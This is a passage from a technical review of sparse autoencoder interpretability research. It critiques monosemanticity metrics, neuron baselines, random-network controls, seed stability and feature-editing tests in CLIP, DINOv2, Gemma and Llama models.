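| Second parrot and ruler | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

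The products add up to 0.81 and the weights to 1.7, so the score is about 0.48. If the unit stopped responding to the ruler, its score would rise to 0.9.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. In this example, that would *lower* the score from 0.27 to 0.24 when the unit stopped responding to the ruler. It would also give a score near zero to any feature that fires on only a few of 50,000 images, but some published scores are 1.00. The published scores and the paper's description of MS as a weighted average therefore fit the version above.

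Pach and colleagues checked MS against human judgement. They showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, from 71 participants in total. The majority agreed with MS 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but over 90% when they differed by 0.8 or more. Since people saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, this supports MS as a measure of a unit's strongest activations more than of its whole activation range.

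The neurons in the table below are the 768 outputs of CLIP's final projection layer. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations from their first few features alone as well as from all of them. About 20 SAE features are active on each image.

| Units | Mean MS | Best MS | Worst MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same number of features | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
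| SAE, 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| SAE, 16 times as many | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| SAE, 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

SAE features have a higher mean score than neurons as well as a higher best score, and the mean is higher even when the SAE has no more features than there are neurons. About 90% of the features in that SAE score higher than the neurons. As the SAE gets wider, the mean peaks at four times the number of neurons and then falls, while the best score keeps rising. However, the best of about 49,000 features will tend to beat the best of 768 even if the features are no better in general, and a feature that fires on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1.

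The improvement also depends on the layer. In layer 11, the average for SAE features was only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.0135 for neurons.

**Sparsity.** Allowing fewer active features raised the mean score but made the reconstruction worse:

| Active features per image | Mean MS | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

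According to the paper's caption, these SAEs have 16 times as many features as neurons, but the row for 20 active features matches the SAE with equal numbers of features and neurons. With only one active feature per image, the SAE in effect sorts images into groups. Its high score shows that narrow groups of similar images score well on MS, even when the SAE discards most of the layer's information.

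Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things classified by species, family and so on. The small first group of features, which had to reconstruct the activations on its own, had an average MS of 0.06. The last and largest group averaged 0.24, and its features tended to match narrower categories. A broad feature, like the animal unit, can therefore get a low score because it is broad, even if it isn't polysemantic.

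### Why neurons score so low on MS

The neuron scores are suspiciously uniform, since hundreds of neurons are unlikely to all be equally polysemantic. In every layer, the mean is 0.0135 with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, and the best and worst scores both round to 0.01.

The rescaling explains most of this. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so those images get no weight. The neurons' activations here can be positive or negative, and a typical value is around the middle of the range, so after rescaling a typical image gets a weight of around a half even though the neuron is not responding to it in any useful sense.

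Take a neuron that reaches 3 on two photographs of parrots, is 0 on eight unrelated images and falls to −3 on another. The rescaled activations are 1 for the parrots, 0.5 for the eight images and 0 for the last. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9}{1 + 16 \times 0.5 + 28 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.9}{16} \approx 0.06.$$

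Setting the neuron's negative values to zero before rescaling would leave only the parrots and give a score of 0.9. The neuron's strongest examples are the same either way.

With thousands of images, the score of such a neuron approaches the average similarity of all pairs of images, whatever the neuron responds to. Results from different image networks support this explanation. When Pach and colleagues compared the images with a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, neurons averaged 0.48 and SAE features averaged between 0.52 and 0.63. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images in three networks and got 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. They found that networks with a higher average also gave higher MS values.

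Under DINOv2, the scores show that SAE features select groups of similar images, but the large ratio between feature and neuron scores doesn't measure how much more monosemantic the features are. To find out whether neurons also select similar images at their strongest activations, researchers would need to exclude ordinary activations from the scores.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a different similarity measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs no second image network. Each image is represented by the set of SAE features that are active on it. For two images with sets $B_n$ and $B_m$, the similarity in their experiments is

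$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|},$$

the number of shared features divided by the number active on either image. If features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on one image and 1, 2, 3 and 5 on the other, the similarity is 3/5. A feature's score is the average over pairs of images that activate it more than its mean training activation.

This avoids the bias that arises when a network represents all images as similar. In one SAE trained on DINOv3, a feature whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food had an MS of about 0.3 but scored only 0.05 on the new measure. However, the new measure uses the SAE to score its own features, so it depends on whether the other features describe the images well. It is also difficult to apply to neurons, because their activations are rarely zero and a researcher would first have to decide when a neuron counts as active.

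### Separating labelled concepts

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, August 2025) compares neurons and SAE features using labelled texts and the separation definition. The labels include four news subjects, 14 categories of encyclopedia entries, emotions, parts of speech and types of named entity.

For each unit, they find the distribution of its activations for each of $k$ concepts, $p_1, \dots, p_k$. Let $M$ be the average of these distributions and $H$ the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is the normalised Jensen–Shannon distance:

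$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

A unit's score is 0 when the unit has the same distribution for every concept and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. The score of a layer or SAE is the average over its units.

| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
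| 16,000 features, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16,000 features, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 features, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65,000 features, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE outperforms the neurons on every dataset, and at a given width the sparser SAE does better. The SAE for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also outperforms that model's neurons on all five datasets.

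It is less clear that these scores measure monosemanticity. Consider three invented units and four news subjects, and count a silent unit as having an activation of 0:

| Activation for sport, business, science, world | Score from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.64 |

The unit that responds only to sport scores lowest, and the unit that responds to everything scores highest. Fereidouni and colleagues partly accept this consequence, saying that a unit that responds to several concepts in clearly different ways may still count as monosemantic. This property is useful for reading a concept from a unit's activation, but it differs from responding to only one concept.

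One of the SAE features presented as highly separable illustrates the difference. Its activations were between 45 and 79 on six mixed-subject sentences whose main subjects were business, sport and world news.

Fereidouni and colleagues make an exception for units whose activations all belong to a single concept, such as sport, and set their score to 1. This is sensible for a real sport detector, but it also gives a score of 1 to any feature that fires on only one text. A feature that fires on three random texts from four equally common subjects has a 1 in 16 chance of finding all three in the same subject. The exception doesn't apply to neurons because, as the same paper points out, they are active on every input.

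Features in wider and sparser SAEs fire less often, so the exception should help these SAEs most. The published averages do not show how much of the improvement comes from it. A fairer analysis would include only features that fire on a minimum number of texts, then shuffle the labels to see what score the same pattern of activity would get by chance. Fereidouni and colleagues exclude rarely active features from their experiments on removing concepts, but they do not describe a similar limit for the separation score.

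As a simpler measure, they also list the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and calculate what share of the listed units appears on every list. For parts of speech, the share was about 38% for neurons and 18% for the smaller SAE. A unit that activates strongly on all text will appear on every list, so this measure partly reflects how many such units a layer has. Even so, 18% is a lot of overlap for features that should each have one meaning.

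The results on removing concepts are mixed as well. When Fereidouni and colleagues used their own method to reduce only the activations typical of the target concept, the effect was more selective with SAE features than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the most relevant units to zero, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. For parts of speech in Gemma, removing neurons reduced accuracy on the target concept by 11.5 percentage points more than on other concepts, while removing SAE features reduced accuracy on the target and other concepts equally.

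If each of those SAE features represented a single part of speech, setting it to zero should have affected mainly that part of speech. The result is more consistent with features that respond to several parts of speech at different levels, a pattern that raises the separation score.

### What a fair baseline needs

The two numerical comparisons have several of the same weaknesses.

| | Pach and colleagues | Fereidouni and colleagues |
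|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Residual-stream coordinates and final outputs | Coordinates of the final hidden state |
| Same number of units | Yes, for the smallest SAE | No |
| Same sparsity | No | No |
| Features that never fire | The formula gives no value | The formula gives no value |
| What improved | Mean and best | Mean |

The choice of neurons favours the SAEs, because neurons inside feed-forward layers would be a stronger baseline. Of the comparisons here, Bricken and colleagues' ratings used the most suitable neurons, but in a very small model.

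Matching the number of units is easy when the SAE can be any size, but matching sparsity takes another step. In the smallest SAE on CLIP's final outputs, 20 of 768 features are active on an average image, so the average feature is active on about 2.6% of images. A researcher could keep each neuron's highest 2.6% of activations and set the rest to zero, then do the same with its lowest 2.6%. Both ends matter because a neuron that can be negative may represent something at either one. The MS of neurons and features would then be based on similar amounts of activity.

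Thresholding random directions in the same way would show how much of the score comes from sparsity alone. This comparison is needed because the top examples of a random direction can also look alike, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. If thresholded random directions scored nearly as well as SAE features, the particular directions the SAE learned would account for little of the score.

The human study by Pach and colleagues already includes some of the data needed for a fairer comparison. Participants saw 16 top images for each unit, whether it was a neuron or an SAE feature, so the ordinary activations that lower a neuron's MS played no role. The published results combine all the pairs, but the researchers planned to release the individual choices, which would let anyone calculate how often people preferred an SAE feature to a neuron.

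In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, about 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Leaving dead features out of the average is reasonable when the question is whether a typical working feature is more monosemantic than a neuron. But it would be misleading to describe that average as a property of the whole SAE, or to use it to compare SAEs without giving the share of dead features.

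All the measures in this section use existing images or texts rather than optimised inputs, including the human ratings of top images in the study by Pach and colleagues. A unit with a low MS may still have a clear optimised image, because optimisation maximises the unit's activation, while MS also counts ordinary activations.

### Neurons as a stronger baseline in 2026

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a fairly small share of a language model's feed-forward neurons can account for how it produces a particular output. It criticises recent work for leaving out the obvious comparison with neurons, and recommends including one with any new method for finding sparse features. It also suggests that changes in the design of feed-forward layers have made their activations sparser. If so, results for neurons in older models may understate how well neurons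 do in newer ones.

The paper is about which units account for a model's behaviour, so it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. According to the paper, the circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and descriptions of neurons need to improve.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. In 13 publicly available transcoders, a substantial share of the active features in late layers closely matched individual neurons, with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder weights.

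When a feature and a neuron match this closely, they probably respond to many of the same inputs, so the feature's meaning is unlikely to be much clearer than the neuron's. If features are clearer on average, the difference would then have to come mostly from features without a matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski's result may not apply to SAEs on the residual stream, where features have no reason to align with single coordinates.

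Another alternative is to find groups of neurons that work together, which *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) does by decomposing the activations of feed-forward layers. The resulting features performed about as well as SAE features on interpretability benchmarks and better when used to steer the model's output. The same neuron can belong to many groups, so individual neurons can still be polysemantic. But the result does mean that SAEs don't outperform every method that starts from neurons, even though they have an advantage over single neurons.

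## Whether monosemantic SAE features are the units the network uses

Suppose the optimised image for an SAE feature clearly shows a strawberry, and only photographs of strawberries activate the feature, whether strongly or weakly. This selectivity would be an odd coincidence if the feature had nothing to do with how the network works. The best explanation seems to be that training created a unit for strawberries and that later layers use it.

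Training an SAE on a network doesn't change how the network runs. Visualisation follows the path from the input to the SAE's encoder, which is not part of the network. It therefore doesn't test whether the network learned in training the distinction that a feature marks, or whether its later layers use that distinction. The conclusion that SAE features are the units the network uses depends on both.

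### Features of untrained networks

If interpretable features came from what a network had learned, an SAE trained on a network with random weights should not find them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the ordinary models and of three kinds of random model. The first had all its weights randomised, the second kept only the trained weights that convert tokens to and from vectors, and the third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

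A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

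Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may explain this. Any given word is absent from most passages, so the input is already sparse, and random layers may scramble the token vectors without erasing the differences between them. An SAE could then recover a feature for a single word from an untrained network. To check how simple the features were, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models the spread was mostly lower and did not grow with depth.

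A feature in a random network may therefore respond to the word "bridge", but this is not evidence that the network has learned anything about bridges. The result undermines high interpretability scores as evidence of learned computation, especially for features tied to one token. It applies less to features whose inputs have little in common on the surface. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP feature that responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon drawings of crashes, a grouping that similar pixels alone are unlikely to produce.

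*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly for random-network controls. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this with some success.

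A standard statistical correction would remove the weak correlations, but not results that are well above chance yet no better than those from a random network. For those, the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only those in one block, use a partly trained copy, or rotate the activations at random. A rotation keeps all the information in a layer but removes any special role its neurons had.

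An optimised input, such as a prompt found by ADAPT's search, shows what causes a feature to activate but not whether the network uses it. A search on the random network's "bridge" feature would also find "bridge", and deleting the word would stop the feature activating, even though the network's predictions are noise and no later layer makes sensible use of the feature. The feature could equally be a by-product of SAE training. Optimised inputs need the same control as descriptions, so people should rate inputs for features of trained and random networks without knowing which is which.

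### Different seeds and different data

If SAE features were the network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the amount of data, comparing each SAE trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one of the same design trained on 500 million.

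They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature has an agreed partner if both pairings give it the same one. It counts as shared if, in addition, both similarities reach 0.7. For two SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, the percentages were:

| Training tokens | ReLU, agreed partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, agreed partner | BatchTopK, shared |
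|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76 | 28 | 67 | 2 |
| 25 million | 83 | 41 | 80 | 17 |
| 50 million | 85 | 47 | 83 | 29 |

Matched features do not always have the same meaning. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, one feature was described as relating to medical topics such as cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

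Training SAEs on more data did not consistently improve the descriptions of their features. In many settings, SAEs trained on less data had higher interpretability scores than the one trained on 500 million tokens, although few of their features closely matched its features. A feature can therefore be easy to interpret and still fail to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE on more data.

True agreement between independent SAEs may be lower than the table suggests. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the paired features have the same index in both SAEs. Each SAE has at least 16,384 features, so this would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights, which would make them more alike. The table also has no figure for two SAEs both trained on 500 million tokens, so it is hard to say how high the percentages could go.

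One reply is that different features may describe the same structure. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, with all orientations equally common. One SAE might place three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might place them at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets can rebuild every point equally well, and every feature would have a clear image of a curve, yet no two features from different SAEs would have a cosine similarity above 0.5. Both SAEs would describe the network's circle, but using three orientations that the network does not single out.

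The theory in the same paper allows for this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a sample of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that a single set of features minimises the loss. If several sets do equally well, as on the circle, more data will not determine which one the SAE learns. They also cite evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. Flovik's results with SALVE are consistent with this evidence, since ten SAEs had different features but suppressing the main "church" feature of each had nearly the same effect.

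Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed within each pair. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those closely matched a single neuron. With about a million features, only 22,000 (roughly 2%) recurred, so most of the extra features were specific to one training run.

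Many features had also moved little from their random initial values. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder weights of features that did not match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their initial values, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of this size would have a similarity near 0. Activation maximisation follows the encoder weights, so an input optimised for such a feature would partly reflect its random initialisation. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most features that were ever active had moved far from their initial values.

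Before trusting a visualisation, researchers can train a second SAE with a different seed, find the feature that most closely matches the original, and optimise an input for that feature too. If the two features match closely and their inputs show the same thing, the visualisation probably does not depend on the choice of seed.

### Features that divide concepts differently from the network

A feature that recurs in every SAE may still combine or split the concepts the network uses, because all SAEs are trained to produce sparse codes.

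Feature splitting occurs when several narrow features replace one broad feature, often in a larger SAE. The two strawberry features that Jensen found in DINOv3 look like an example, although Jensen did not compare SAEs of different sizes. A reader could label either feature's optimised image "strawberry", but the feature for a single whole strawberry hardly responds to a sliced one. Its image accurately shows what activates the feature but is misleading about how much of the concept the feature covers.

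Splitting a concept into ever narrower features does not always isolate it either. Zhang and colleagues consider sets of ReLU features that must all be active at once. If all the features in a set are active at two points, they are also active at every point on the line between them, so no such set, however large, can pick out a concept whose examples surround examples of something else. They note that this is a particular problem when separating a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one.

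In feature absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on some inputs it should detect because a narrower feature represents them instead. In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, most birds produce the activation vector (1, 0), and parrots produce (1, 1). An SAE could use one feature for "bird" and another for what distinguishes parrots from other birds. If decoder directions have length 1, a parrot would activate both features at 1, for a sparsity penalty proportional to 2. Alternatively, a "parrot" feature with decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) could reconstruct the whole vector by itself, for a penalty proportional to 1.41. Training favours this solution because its penalty is lower. The "bird" feature then has encoder weights (1, −1) and is zero for every parrot.

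The optimised image for this "bird" feature would show a bird, and so would all its strongest dataset examples. They would not reveal that the feature misses parrots, because visualisation shows what activates a feature, not which relevant inputs fail to. A researcher would have to run photographs of parrots through the SAE to detect this. The layer itself represents parrots as birds, and only the sparsity penalty causes the SAE's "bird" feature to exclude them. Training on more data does not reliably prevent absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues often measured less of it in SAEs trained on less data.

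Dense features are active on a large share of inputs, so they are less likely to have a single meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studies features active on more than 10% of tokens and finds that they tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one such pair from Gemma 2 2B, feature 7541 was active on facts about casinos and feature 2009 on a passage about looking for a buyer. In another text, they were active on healthcare and a press conference. A prompt search for feature 7541 might well return fluent text about a single subject, but a label based on that subject would be wrong for the next text.

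The paper tested this by pushing the model's activations towards one feature of a pair and having a language model judge which feature the continuation fitted. For these two features, the judge could not determine which one fitted in about 4% of cases when it was given examples of the pair's activity from the same text, and in 71% when the examples came from other texts. This suggests that the pair tracks whichever idea is current, although the paper does not rule out that it represents a general property that people find hard to name.

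Dense features do not seem to be accidents of training. A new SAE trained on activations with the dense features' subspace removed learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other features did not have this effect. Some dense features also affect the output without having a recognisable pattern, so a network can use a feature that has no clear visualisation. For instance, removing the direction of feature 14325 had an unusually large effect on how uncertain the model was about the next token.

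No single direction can capture a curved structure, such as the circle of orientations above. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of temperature. A feature labelled cold weather is active at one end of a curve, and one labelled extreme heat at the other. Prompt searches for the two would probably return blizzards and heatwaves. Each result would be accurate, but together they would look like two separate concepts, without showing the scale that connects them or the mild temperatures in between.

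On synthetic data, Goodfire found that SAEs can also represent a curved structure with a few shared features that act like the axes of a map. Such a feature is most active at the far end of its axis, a point that may have no special meaning for the network. Goodfire proposes finding groups of features with related patterns of activity and studying the space they span together. Visualising each feature separately misses the relation between them, which is part of what the network represents.

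### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units and the connections between them that accounts for how a model performs a task. If SAE features are the network's units and neurons are not, circuits made of SAE features should be smaller or more accurate than circuits made of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" in a sentence that begins "The parents", and a lower one in a sentence that begins "The parent".

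The score $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers leave its units alone and set all others to their average activations. Its faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the model with every unit averaged scores 0 and the circuit scores 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, checks that the preference disappears when the researchers set the circuit's own units to their averages.

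About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, which put neurons level with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the outputs of feed-forward layers as "neurons". Using the activations inside those layers, where each neuron has its own nonlinearity, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. Neurons also leave nothing out, whereas an SAE circuit may need an extra term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

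The task is simple, with four kinds of sentence, and the results do not show that neurons are the units the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasises that several incompatible explanations can account for the same behaviour equally well. If circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features both account for the network's behaviour on this task, their success does not show which units it uses.

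Shabalin and Piotrowski provide more direct evidence in favour of neurons, though they studied transcoders instead of SAEs. They kept only the most active neurons in a layer and added a simple trained correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when a transcoder replaced the layer, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

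They also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that matched single neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. This test covers only very small changes, so the remaining features may still matter for larger ones.

Single neurons are worse than transcoder features at detecting some specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked out the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase. The feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B was given the Russian word for "red" to translate, three polysemantic neurons activated, and the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded specifically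 to red. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts as units, but in these cases the learned features reveal something that can't be seen in single neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a model whose true units are known. Each feed-forward layer's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder recovered these vectors more accurately than an SAE trained to reconstruct the output, and its closest matches had an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. A transcoder also receives the layer's input, so it has more information about which neurons produced a given sum. The experiment suggests that an SAE may not find a network's units even when sparse units exist.

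All this makes neurons a serious alternative to SAE features as candidates for the units the network uses inside feed-forward layers. It doesn't apply much to the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special role.

### Changing a feature to test its meaning

Despite these objections, a particular feature could still be one the network uses. The most direct test is to predict from the feature's meaning how changing it should affect the output, then make the change and check. Stevens and colleagues do this for image models. They move an activation vector along a feature's decoder direction, the same edit that produced the pictures from a steered generator, and run the rest of the model on the result.

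In one example, a classifier built on CLIP recognised a photograph of a blue jay. Stevens and colleagues selected the bird's wing, and the dataset examples of the most active feature there suggested "blue feathers". When they suppressed the feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, because the new answer is what we would expect if the feature represents blue feathers.

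A second example used DINOv2 and a classifier that labels each part of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature throughout a photograph changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" but left the other areas essentially unchanged.

The interpretations of both features came from dataset examples, so the experiments do not test whether an *optimised image* would have led to the same predictions. SALVE comes closer to testing this with its golf-ball feature, but its edits depend only on the decoder weights, while the image depends on the encoder. Stevens and colleagues also found their examples by exploring features with an interactive tool. Their results show that some features pass the test, but not how many would.

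What an edit shows also depends on where in the network it is made. In the sand example, only DINOv2's final transformer layer and a simple classifier came after the edit, and the researchers had trained that classifier separately to read the labels from the activations. The test shows that the decoder direction carries information about sand that a classifier can use, but not that DINOv2 itself uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a classifier trained on a BERT with random weights could partly predict the tone of film reviews. An editing experiment that relies on a separately trained classifier therefore also needs a random-network control.

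An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In the parrot example, suppressing the "bird" feature would not change the network's output for a photograph of a parrot, because absorption has already made the feature zero there. Removing a feature may also have no effect because another part of the network compensates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence of such compensation, and of the opposite error, in which an edit changes the output by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

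A fair test of visualisation would begin with a random sample of features. For each one, a person would use only the optimised inputs to write down how suppressing the feature should change the output. The researchers would then suppress the feature in an early or middle layer, so that most of the original network still had to process the change. They would also make edits of the same size along single neurons, random directions and the matching feature of an SAE trained with another seed. If the predictions were right more often for SAE features than for neurons and random directions, the visualisations would have identified something that the network uses. If the matching features from the other SAE did equally well, the result would not depend on one training run.
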